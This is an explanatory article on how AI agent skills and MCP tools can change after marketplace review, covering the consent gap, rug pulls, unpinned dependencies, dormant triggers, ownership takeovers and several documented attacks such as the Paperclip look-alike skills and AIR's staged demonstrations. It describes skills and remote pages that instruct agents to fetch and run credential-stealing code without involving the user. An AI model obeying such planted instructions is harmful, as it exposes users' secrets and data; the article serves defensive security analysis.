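# Agent skills that change after installation: can marketplaces still be trusted?

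## What a skill is, and what is trusted when one is installed

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that gives an AI agent a new ability. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans the steps of a task and carries them out by running commands, reading and writing files, and contacting websites, often with little supervision. The AI company Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex.

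Many users find skills on public marketplaces, most of which run some automatic check for malicious content. The check covers the skill only as it was on the day the check ran. The skill may then stay installed for months, and what it makes the agent do can change in that time.

### Inside the folder

The format's official *Specification*, from Agent Skills, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and a description, of up to 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on their form. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and materials such as templates.

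Li and colleagues give a harmless example of a skill, pdf-processing. According to its description, it extracts text and tables from PDF files. Its instructions, a few sentences long, are to download the PDF if it is on the web, run the bundled script extract.py on it, write the results to the output directory, and run merge.py if the user wants files combined. Someone who pays a lot of invoices might install it so that the agent can copy the totals into a spreadsheet.

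The agent loads such a skill in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When the model matches a request to a skill's description, the agent loads all of that skill's SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only when the task needs them. The agent can run a script such as extract.py without reading it, in which case only the script's output, here the invoice totals, enters the text the model works from.

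An MCP server also extends an agent. It is a program, on the user's machine or someone else's, that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from November 2024. A PDF server would offer a defined operation, such as "extract text", with a defined input, and the agent would call it. A skill instead supplies prose for the model to interpret, along with code that runs wherever the agent runs. Li and colleagues see this as a loss of structure, because the model receives a skill's instructions and the data it works on as the same kind of text. Using prose also lets people who have never programmed write skills.

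### How marketplaces list and install skills

A skill marketplace is a public site or registry where users find and install skills. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, hosts the skills itself. It accepts uploads from anyone whose GitHub account is at least a week old, and every publication creates a new version record that cannot change, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Each listing page shows the skill's owner, versions, download count and security scan results.

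The web company Vercel runs skills.sh, a site that ranks skills kept in their publishers' own repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. A skill appears on skills.sh once people start installing it. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls the site "a leaderboard, not a registry". SkillsMP and skills.rest also index public GitHub repositories, as Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026).

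Installing a skill takes one command. On skills.sh, the command names the GitHub account and repository, and the tool fetches the skill (skills.sh, *Documentation*). Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Maliciousness* that "installation is a copy": the folder goes where the agent looks for skills, and from then on the skill works inside the agent's existing session. The pdf-processing skill can therefore use the files, saved credentials and network connection the agent already had.

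The marketplaces have grown fast. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) followed ClawHub through the first half of 2026 and found that its listings nearly doubled in 91 days. The latest counts come from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The only figures for skills.sh are Vercel's own, the larger of them from its *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*.

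| Marketplace | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP | 73,193 skills | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | over 4 million skill files | published November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| skills.rest | 25,187 skills | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| ClawHub | 33,399 listings | 20 March 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 65,175 listings | 22 June 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
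| ClawHub | 68,096 listings | 14 July 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 85,130 skills collected | published November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| skills.sh | over 45,000 skills | early 2026 | Vercel |
| skills.sh | over 60,000 skills | undated | Vercel |

These numbers measure different things, and the SkillsMP figure of four million counts files. For *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) searched four marketplaces in June 2026 with 110 keywords from software engineering and collected 775,790 results. Removing repeats within each marketplace left 29,416, and removing repeats across marketplaces left 25,139. Much of the drop probably comes from single skills that matched many keywords, so it does not show how many listings are copies. It is still a good reason to distrust any headline total published without a counting method.

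### What the user approves and what the agent can do

A user who installs pdf-processing has agreed to a PDF tool. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between that agreement and the access that comes with it. They write *A* for the set of all actions open to the agent (file operations, network calls, starting other programs) and *D* for the actions the skill declares in its description and the optional fields of its header. The user approves *D*, plus whatever they read in SKILL.md when they installed it, but grants *A*. *A* minus *D* contains everything the agent could do that has nothing to do with PDFs, such as reading the user's login keys or sending a folder to an unknown server.

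In their account, three features of the grant widen the gap. It carries over to new sessions without new approval. A single approval covers harmless and irreversible actions alike. The grant also survives changes to the content, because the approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its text. If the author of pdf-processing, or someone who has stolen the author's account, rewrites the instructions, the new text inherits the approval the user gave to the old one.

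How much harm this allows depends on the agent program. The same SKILL.md runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API, but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. Pandey and colleagues note that installing a skill gives its author authority to direct an agent that already has privileges, but creates no new ones. If the agent asks before each shell command, the user gets another chance to object. But the essay *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that a user who has already approved shell commands, file edits and network access for the session has approved them for every installed skill.

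The header has one field that looks like a permission list, allowed-tools. In the specification, this experimental field lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent, listing a tool there removes its confirmation prompt and leaves all other tools available. So the field can let more tools run without confirmation, but it doesn't restrict the agent to the tools listed.

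To measure how much skills leave undeclared, the same researchers scanned 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026, using a language model to read each folder and note what its contents could do. It found evidence that half the listings could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach credentials. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared any tools, and 457 of those understated what the folder could do. The sample leaves out the most and least popular skills, so these are not rates for the whole market. They also measure capabilities rather than attacks, and 5.4% of the listings were judged suspicious or malicious. Most of the gap between what skills declare and what they can do comes from ordinary, useful skills, so it is hard to close by looking for bad actors.

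### Review, installation and use

Suppose a marketplace scans the pdf-processing skill in March, a user installs it in May, and the agent uses it to open an invoice in September. Trust in the skill rests on the March scan, six months before any damage would happen.

A skill's content may change between review and installation. According to *skills registry threat models*, the "version" of a skill hosted in a GitHub repository tends to mean whatever the main branch holds when the user fetches it, so a skill scanned in March can contain unscanned text when someone installs it in May. ClawHub narrows this gap by keeping fixed version records, which let a scan result refer to one exact release. On skills.sh, Vercel's system starts a review when an installation is reported, and repeats it if the folder's contents differ from the last reviewed copy. The first person to install a changed skill therefore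 appears to get it before the review has finished.

The interval between installation and use is longer because it lasts until the user deletes the skill. During that time, an update can replace the folder, a script can fetch something new from the web, or a condition can trigger instructions that were there from the start. Li and colleagues observe that the agent program reads SKILL.md and its companion files without comparing them with the version the user approved.

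Programmers have long called this weakness time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. An attacker can swap the file between the two steps, so the program opens a file it never checked. In this case the gap may last a fraction of a second, and the fix is to make sure the program checks and uses the same object.

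A skill can be used months after it was scanned. One can make sure that the folder used in September is, byte for byte, the folder scanned in March, but this is only a partial fix because the agent's behaviour also depends on the user's request, the model, and any page or package that the skill fetches while it runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reading a skill's contents does not reveal everything those contents will lead an agent to do across all the requests a user might make.

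### What a marketplace's approval asserts

ClawHub's best audit result is "Pass", which OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines as "No visible issue above low risk was found". It adds that an audit is no guarantee. The audit covers the files and metadata of one submitted release and mainly checks for coherence, meaning whether the name, summary, requested access and content fit what a user would reasonably expect. A user could reasonably expect pdf-processing to run a local script and write to an output directory, but not to read the browser's saved passwords.

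A "Pass" means that on the day of the audit, ClawHub's checks found nothing visible above low risk in the files of one release. It does not cover later releases, future changes to web pages the skill reads, or the author's intentions.

Skills need to pass less vetting to be listed on skills.sh. The directory shows audit results from outside security companies on each skill's page, but excludes a skill only if it fails all of these audits. Vercel also hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search results, and shows a warning to anyone who reaches them directly. Sources conflict on whether SkillsMP scans skills. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for it, while Pandey and colleagues cite the site's own documentation as evidence of automated scanning at installation.

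The major marketplaces do not require a person to approve a skill before the public can install it. In this sense, Li and colleagues are right that the marketplaces impose no mandatory security review. The claim would be too strong if it meant no checks at all, since OpenClaw describes upload gates, automated scans, user reports and moderator action. Xiong and Zhang warn against taking a status label as evidence that anyone has examined the skill. In June 2026, 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

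A user who relies on a "Pass" is usually trusting the file, its publisher and the marketplace at once. Trust in a file applies only to specific bytes. A user can justify it by carefully reading SKILL.md and both scripts, but it no longer holds once any of them changes. Trust in a publisher extends to future updates, so it depends on both the publisher's honesty and the security of the publisher's account. It can fail even if nobody does anything wrong, because registries let publishers rename, merge and transfer skills, and *skills registry threat models* notes that an update may leave the user with a skill whose owner is not the one they chose. Trust in a marketplace depends on its practices, such as how well it scans skills, whether it checks them again after an update, and whether it can reach people who already have a bad copy.

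### What could keep an approval valid

A marketplace's approval of a skill in March is evidence about the skill as it was then. It is still an open question whether the marketplace must review the skill again after publication, or obtain proof of what is running, before a user in September has reason to rely on the skill.

Vercel leaves the main burden with the user. It compares skills to the web, where people decide for themselves which publishers to trust, although its own system does review changed skills again. A marketplace could go further and require a new review before every update reaches users. That would take time and money for each release, and it would miss content that changes outside the skill's folder. Users can also pin a skill, so that the agent accepts only one exact version, identified by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. The folder then stays the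 same, so any faults in it remain unfixed.

Runtime attestation would supply signed evidence, while the agent works, of exactly which software and configuration it is running. It is debatable whether this evidence would reveal much about a skill written in prose. Other proposals are meant to limit the harm when bad changes get through. They include giving each skill only the access its task requires, monitoring what the agent does with the skill, and letting the marketplace disable copies already installed. With these limits, a malicious update to pdf-processing in September could still steal the invoices, but little else.

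## How an installed skill comes to behave differently

An installed skill can start to behave differently in seven main ways, most of which don't change the files on the user's machine.

An installed skill may behave differently because of a malicious change, a compromise or an honest change. In a malicious change, the publisher intends harm, from the start or later. In a compromise, someone else takes control of an account, domain or package that an honest publisher's skill depends on. In an honest change, nobody intends harm, but a maintainer rewrites a rule or a new model comes out, and the skill no longer does what its user expected. Checking a publisher's reputation mainly helps against malicious changes, since a well-regarded publisher can still lose a password or release a bad fix.

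To compare the seven routes, suppose the pdf-processing skill has a few more parts. SKILL.md directs the agent to a page on the author's website that lists the layouts of common invoices. The script extract.py uses a PDF library written by someone else. For scanned invoices, the agent calls a remote MCP server that turns images into text. A user installs the skill in May, when all of this is harmless, and records a hash of the folder. In September the skill behaves differently, and the user computes the hash again.

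### A published update

In the simplest case, the publisher releases a new version. The user installs it by running an update command, unless the agent program updates skills automatically. The new files replace the old ones under the approval the user gave in May, and the agent follows the new instructions from the next invoice on.

An update is easier to trace than a change by any other route, because the skill's files change and GitHub or ClawHub normally keeps a history that shows when. But Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism notifies users when installed content has changed, so users have to check for themselves.

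Most updates are probably ordinary maintenance. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) sampled 7,959 skill files from public GitHub repositories. At least 40% had more than one version, and the median gap between versions was under three days. Among 2,608 skills whose text differed between the first and last version, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. An annotator who read 120 of the edits found that the most common aims were to add content, to follow a change in code or tools, and to correct an error. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), also based on GitHub, found mostly improvements too. Frequent changes were concentrated in a small group of complex, project-specific skills.

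Agents follow these edits. Wang and colleagues gave four agents 80 tasks drawn from real revisions that had added a rule, such as a command to run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of tasks with the old text and 81% with the new. The other three agents' rates rose by 16 to 36 percentage points. In a separate test on single answers, adding only the new rule to the old text produced about two thirds of the full effect, so a one-line edit can change behavior substantially. These rules were harmless, and a model might refuse an openly harmful one, so a malicious publisher would have good reason to make the new line look like maintenance.

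### Remote content rewritten after review

Anyone who can edit the page of invoice layouts can change what the agent does with the next invoice. The agent fetches the page and reads it alongside SKILL.md, and nothing marks which of the two texts the user approved. If a skill downloads code instead of text, whoever controls the download controls what runs. Li and colleagues note that the address can serve harmless content while a marketplace reviews the skill and different content afterwards.

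A change to the page takes effect the next time the agent fetches it, and the files in the skill's folder stay the same. If the user keeps logs, they may include a copy of what the agent read, but the page may have changed back by the time anyone checks it.

Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, relied on outside sources of instructions that the survey classed as untrusted. Those skills had been installed 6.7 million times in total. The survey counted references to outside sources but did not measure how many of those sources later changed or turned harmful.

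Remote content also changes for legitimate reasons. Web services alter their interfaces, addresses move, and default settings change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) argues that whether a change matters depends on how the skill uses the changed item. A new version number in a background note may be irrelevant, while the same number in a command can break the task. Automated checks that ignored this difference had a false-positive rate of 40%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, observes that an attacker can exploit the same dependence on outside conditions by changing those conditions without changing the skill.

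### An unpinned dependency

Scripts often rely on packages of other people's code, called dependencies. If extract.py doesn't specify a version of its PDF library, the computer may download whichever version is newest when the script runs. The library's maintainer can then change how the skill behaves, possibly without knowing the skill exists.

SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes a case involving uv, a common tool for running Python scripts. A skill's script lists its dependencies in comments at the top. uv reads the list, sets up a temporary environment, downloads the latest version of each package and runs the script, all without asking the user. The package is harmless when the marketplace reviews the skill, but its owner can publish a harmful version months later, which the script will then use. SafeDep does not regard this as a flaw in uv, since script authors can specify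 versions.

The skill's folder shows no sign of the change. The package registry's release history shows that a new version came out, but not whether a given user's computer ran it.

Li and colleagues describe a variant that starts with an invented package name. Language models help write many skills, and they sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. A script that needs such a package will fail until someone notices the name, registers it and supplies the code.

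An update made in good faith can also cause problems. If the PDF library starts returning table columns in a different order, the agent may copy tax amounts into the totals column. Mature software projects guard against this with automated tests and with lock files, which record the exact version of every dependency. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that authors publish skills without these safeguards.

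### An MCP rug pull

An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each. The user usually approves the server once, and the operator can change the tools afterwards.

Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines it as a provider maliciously changing a tool's functions, data access or permission requirements after the user has approved the tool. The paper traces the problem to the client, the part of the agent program that talks to the server. Clients typically don't fetch and check an approved tool's full definition each time they use it. If the tool's name and version look the same, the user isn't asked to approve it again.

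PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* had found working demonstrations of rug pulls but no named victim by April 2026. It distinguishes two forms of the attack. In one, the operator rewrites the tool descriptions or input formats. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, explains that the model treats a description as guidance, so the new text can influence the agent as soon as it loads the tool list, before it calls any tool. A sentence added to the text-recognition tool's description could lead the agent to send more than the scanned invoice. It could even change how the agent uses other servers that the user trusts.

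In the other form, the operator changes the code behind the tools but leaves their descriptions the same. The server could start keeping a copy of every invoice while returning the same text as before. Comparing the tool list with a saved copy would reveal a rewritten description but not this change, and the user may have no way to notice it.

A user can inspect a local server's code and stay on one version, but the operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without notice. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists less direct ways a server can change. An operator can redirect the server's address or make a series of changes too small to attract attention, and one of the server's dependencies can become malicious.

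Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks to measure how often tools change in practice. Seven tools changed their responses even though their version numbers stayed the same, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. The count includes all changes, even harmless ones, but misses any tool that steals data while giving its usual responses.

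*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) covered far more servers, but only their public listings. It tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of listings changed in some way, and 3.3% had a changed description. These descriptions are limited to 100 characters and are separate from the tool descriptions that servers send to agents, so the figures provide little evidence about rug pulls. They do show that many servers change routinely.

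### A dormant trigger

A dormant trigger activates hidden behaviour that the author put in the skill's folder before publication. The trigger might be a date, a number of uses or a certain kind of user. For instance, the script extract.py could work normally until 1 September and then start sending invoices elsewhere. The model would receive only the extracted totals, which could still be correct.

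All the evidence is in the folder from the start, unless the trigger is a signal from outside. A reviewer could in principle have found it before the skill was listed, and the user could still find it in September. But comparing old and new copies of the folder won't reveal it, because they are identical.

A condition alone doesn't make a skill suspicious. A tax skill may properly apply a new rate from 1 January, and a user who hadn't noticed that rule would also see the skill's behaviour change overnight.

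### A new owner

A change of owner may not alter anything at first, but it lets the new owner make changes later. Someone who takes over the author's GitHub account can publish an update to pdf-processing. Someone who registers the author's expired domain can rewrite the page of invoice layouts that the skill fetches, and someone who gains control of the PDF library it depends on can release a new version.

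A stolen account is the clearest case of a compromised honest publisher. Li and colleagues point out that the attacker gains the skill's reputation and existing users, and can reach those users through what looks like a routine update. An attacker who relies on a lookalike name has to persuade each new user to install something. Attackers can get a similar opportunity without theft if a registry or code host lets a newcomer claim the name of an abandoned project.

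An owner can also willingly sell or hand over a skill, and the new owner may be honest, careless or malicious. Account histories and domain records may show the transfer, but a user who only sees the agent at work will probably miss it.

### A new model or agent program

A skill can also behave differently without an attacker, even if the skill, its web pages and its packages stay the same. SKILL.md is prose, and another model may interpret it differently. The model provider or the developer of the agent program may change the model, or the user may switch to a product that uses another one. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the user may get no warning. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can update a model without changing the address programs use to reach it, and that they publish release notes but rarely disclose what has got worse.

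Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. Instructions to write out internal reasoning can also trigger refusals, after which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may handle the request. If SKILL.md included an instruction to explain the thinking behind each total, a user who moved to Fable 5 might have some invoices read by Opus 4.8 instead.

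A skill can also behave differently because the agent program that runs it has changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made Claude Code worse for some users. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three changes by 20 April. Its API, which gives developers direct access to the same models, was unaffected.

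Three months later, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newest models, with no measured loss on its coding evaluations. But a skill whose author tested it with the old instructions now runs without most of them.

Some differences come from the program that runs the skill. Claude Code uses the allowed-tools field to determine which tools a skill may use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read the field, according to Li and colleagues. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 25 of 163 skills contain settings for one particular agent program, which other programs may use, ignore or reject.

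*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skills with eight models and three agent programs. On a scheduling task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in a minimal program but 0 in OpenCode, where a formatting error made its output unreadable. Across all models, adding a skill lowered the score on 15% of tasks. The figure was 7% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, and 25% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Other installed skills can also affect the outcome. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), two models got their best results in OpenCode when 200 skills were available, but both did better in another program, Pi CLI, when there were 900.

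These comparisons show that a skill's effect depends on the model and program around it. There is much less evidence about what happens when a user keeps a skill and upgrades the model. The closest measurements come from other uses of written instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a query. Qwen 3 got 22.6% of the judgements wrong that Qwen 2.5 had got right. For an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the figure was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so the wording of instructions affects how well they work after an upgrade. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) also found that an update can raise average accuracy and still break individual cases, and that no single warning sign works across tasks.

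Wang and colleagues have the best evidence against the idea that newer models respond differently to the same skill. They compared older and newer generations of the same model families and found that adding a rule to a skill raised compliance by similar amounts in both. The average increase was 41 percentage points in the open-weight models, and the data make a difference between generations of more than about 8 points unlikely. However, the test used single answers and mostly small models, and it measured only whether the model followed one added rule. Skill authors also seldom mention models as a reason for an edit. Only 0.4% of edit titles named a model version, though authors may adapt to a new model without saying so.

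Better evidence may come from *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers plan to run 11 current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, in each of four agent programs, but so far they have only four tasks and have published the design without results. For now, it is reasonable to expect a major model upgrade to break some skills and improve others. None of these studies counted how often an upgrade makes a skill do something its user would object to, so that frequency is unknown.

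### Would the folder's hash change?

The table shows what the user with the recorded hash would find in September.

| Route | What happens to pdf-processing | When it takes effect | Possible trace | Does the folder's hash change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published update | The author releases a new extract.py | First use after the update | Changed files, public version history | Yes |
| Rewritten remote content | Someone edits the page of invoice layouts | Next time the agent reads the page | Agent logs, if the user keeps them | No |
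| Unpinned dependency | The PDF library's maintainer releases a new version | Next run that downloads the library | Release history of the library | No |
| MCP rug pull | The operator changes the text-recognition tool's description or code | When the agent next loads or calls the tool | A saved copy of the old description; perhaps nothing if only the code changed | No |
| Dormant trigger | The date that the author wrote into extract.py arrives | When the condition holds | The trigger itself, in the folder since May | No |
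| New owner | A stranger takes over the author's account or expired domain | Next update, or next time the agent reads the page | Account or domain records | Yes if the stranger updates the skill; no if only the web page changes |
| New model or agent program | The user's agent moves to a new model | First use with the new model | Release notes, model version in logs | No |

The hash changes only when someone alters the installed files, so it misses five of the seven routes completely and part of a sixth. This count assumes the folder holds only the author's files. A script that saves its downloads there would change the hash with every new release of the library. The agent could also change the hash by editing the skill, since Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 is good at updating skills while it works. The user would then see a changed hash even though the publisher had not released a new version.

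A hash mismatch also doesn't show why a skill changed, because a spelling correction produces one just as a malicious edit by the publisher or an account thief does. If the edits that Wang and colleagues found on GitHub are typical, most mismatches will come from honest maintenance.

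## Documented cases in agent skills and tools

At least two real attacks have used a skill or tool that was harmless when first published. In July 2026 someone listed clean copies of popular skills on skills.sh and made them malicious six days later. An MCP server for sending email had a run of clean versions before it began copying every message to an outsider in September 2025. Security companies have also staged such changes to show that the attack works. But most of the malicious skills researchers have counted seem to have been malicious when first published.

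### The Paperclip look-alikes

Paperclip, an open-source program for coordinating AI agents, comes with a set of skills. On 2 July 2026 someone using the GitHub account karli-paperclip registered a look-alike web domain, created a GitHub organisation with a similar name and copied all of Paperclip's source code into it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* uses the repository's history, archived pages of skills.sh and tests of the malware to reconstruct what happened next.

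The copied skills first showed installs on skills.sh on 5 July, when one already showed 2,264. Their files were still identical to the originals, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong. On 6 July the attacker put malicious code into the copy of the Paperclip program in the same repository, but did not change the skills' own documents. On 11 July the attacker changed the skills by adding the same malicious setup guide in seven places. An agent that followed the guide fetched a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The program searched more than 100 places where developers keep login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

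A user who read only the main skill files would have missed this, because those files still described ordinary tasks. The agent opened the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The attacker took advantage of this staged loading, which skills use to save space in the model's context. Several of the skills also referred the agent to another skill in the set, which referred it to the guide, so a skill could lead an agent to the malware without containing anything suspicious itself.

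Zenity's researchers found the skills late on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills in a test environment for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, though copies may remain on users' machines. By then the malicious versions had been public for three weeks and had appeared repeatedly among the site's trending skills.

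The family's install counters totaled more than 1.7 million, but the number of victims is unknown. Vercel counts installs, and many users probably installed several of the skills together, so one person can be counted more than once. An install also doesn't show that the malware ran, since the agent first had to follow the setup guide or start the altered program. Zenity advises treating a machine as compromised if the malware ran on it, and otherwise as exposed and in need of checking.

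Install counts suggest that most downloads came after the attackers made the skills malicious, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes the attackers as waiting for downloads to accumulate first. On 11 July, six of the skills showed a combined 46,600 installs on a list of the past day's trending skills. Even if that was one day's total, and each of the previous six days had matched it, only about 326,000 installs, less than a fifth of the final figure, would date from 11 July or earlier.

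Most people who installed these skills probably got a malicious copy straight away, because the attacker changed the skills after listing them but before these people installed them. Only early users had a clean copy, which would have become malicious only if they fetched the published update. The attack also relied on remote content, because the guide fetched the malware from a server whose owner could replace it at any time. On 30 July the attacker added another trigger, which ran the malware automatically when someone installed the copied Paperclip program.

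The same person had much less success on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. On 13 July they published a package that imitated a tool called Browser Use, together with a skill that told agents to install it. Researchers caught the package in under two hours. On 20 July the person published a second package under a name similar to Paperclip, and someone spotted it in less than an hour. Downloads of both packages continued until 26 July.

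The two hours and three weeks are hard to compare directly because the malware was in different places. The Python packages contained the code that stole credentials, so anyone who scanned them could find it, while the skills contained written instructions to fetch such code from elsewhere. The packages also appear to have been malicious from the start on PyPI, whereas the skills became malicious later. Even so, outside researchers can find malware quickly when they watch every new release in a registry. On skills.sh, the malicious change went unreported until someone happened to test those skills.

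### An email server and a stolen account

The package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through the service Postmark. A developer with no connection to Postmark published it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that version 1.0.16 secretly sent the developer a copy of every outgoing email. Earlier versions had sent only the intended emails.

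In this real attack, a published update exploited the interval between installation and use. The emails still reached their recipients, so users had no reason to suspect anything. Only the code had changed, so comparing the tool's description with a saved copy would not have revealed this form of rug pull. Koi estimated the number of affected organisations from download figures and named none of them.

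An MCP server set to use the latest version can change with no action by the user, because it fetches any new release each time the agent loads it. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports this from an analysis by the security company Noma. According to Noma, skills are better protected against attacks that rely on such changes because they are usually static files that users update by hand. That fits the Paperclip case, where early users' copies stayed clean until they fetched the new files. Manual updates don't protect someone who installs a skill after it has changed, or whose skill reads a web page that someone else can edit.

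In the TrojanPony campaign, which the security company AIR described in November 2026, an honest publisher lost control of their repositories. Most of the campaign consisted of fake copies of popular skills, but it grew in November when the attackers used a stolen GitHub access token to put malware into 20 repositories belonging to one developer. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that one of these, learning-cmake, had about 3,300 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The attackers also added an automated job that sent them secrets from the project's build system.

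This case counts as a change of owner because someone else took over the power to publish. The victims were people who fetched the projects after the takeover. The newspaper doesn't identify learning-cmake as a skill, so the case is weaker evidence about skills than the Paperclip campaign, but a publisher who keeps skills on GitHub is exposed to the same theft.

### Changes staged by security companies

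AIR had run its own demonstration earlier in 2026. Its researchers built brand-landingpage, a skill advertised as a way to design a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill directed the agent to setup instructions on a plausibly named documentation site that AIR controlled. At first the link led to the real Stitch documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

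AIR rewrote remote content after the skill had passed review, in the interval between installation and use. The skill's own files didn't have to change, so scanning the folder again would have given the same result. According to The Hacker News, the scanners AIR tested included those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones skills.sh uses. All of them checked the submitted files and passed the skill. Anthropic warns of this risk in its documentation for skills that fetch outside web pages.

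To find users quickly, AIR proposed adding the skill to an existing collection of 156 skills with around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared under a star count that reflected other people's work. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to question a setup step.

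In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the experiment's remaining records on GitHub, including the proposal, its review and the skill file, which was still online in late September. The file contained no malicious line. It told the agent to treat the documentation as the authority on how to install the software, and to install it without involving the user. Hoppe notes that an honest author might write the same about a new and fast-changing tool. Only the documentation's address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where Google keeps the real documentation.

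AIR says the skill reached over 26,000 agents. The figure comes from the email addresses its script sent back, and only AIR has those records. In *Plugin4Shell*, a later report on a different flaw, AIR says it "seized control" of these agents. The script ran with whatever access the agent had, so it could have done more, but collecting an email address does not demonstrate full control of each machine. The Hacker News and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* both advise scepticism about the figures, because AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same report. The method is much better supported than the number, because Hoppe could examine the skill and anyone can see that its author was free to edit the linked site.

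In its next project, SkillJacking, AIR reported that it had been able to take over 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, these skills drew code or instructions from dead links, which AIR then registered. AIR itself describes taking over the repositories behind the skills. The two descriptions are compatible if many of the links pointed to abandoned GitHub accounts whose names AIR could claim.

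In this demonstration, the original authors did nothing after publication except let an address lapse. The attack combined a new owner with remote content, and it could have come at any time while the skill stayed installed. In one respect this is more worrying than the first experiment, because AIR didn't have to persuade anyone to install anything. But the figure of 134,000 again comes from AIR. Sequoia, an investor in the company, repeats it and describes those agents as under AIR's control. The figure is better read as a count of agents that had installed a vulnerable skill, since the link's new owner can't influence an agent until it follows the link.

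Sequoia also lists what AIR sells, including a filter that checks skills before installation, a monitor for running agents, and a control panel that can withdraw a bad skill from thousands of agents. AIR released a skill scanner on the day it published SkillJacking. The company therefore has a reason to choose the largest available number, though that doesn't make its findings false. Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the totals.

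Orca Security, a cloud security company, demonstrated a delayed attack through ordinary updates on a skill platform that scanned each skill at creation and again only when it became popular. An author could pass the first scan with a harmless version and publish a harmful one afterwards. The platform's update command updated all of a user's installed skills at once, so a user updating one skill would also get the changed version of another. Orca used weaknesses like these in three complete attacks, with skills that had passed the platform's security audits. Each attack left the attacker's code running persistently on the machine.

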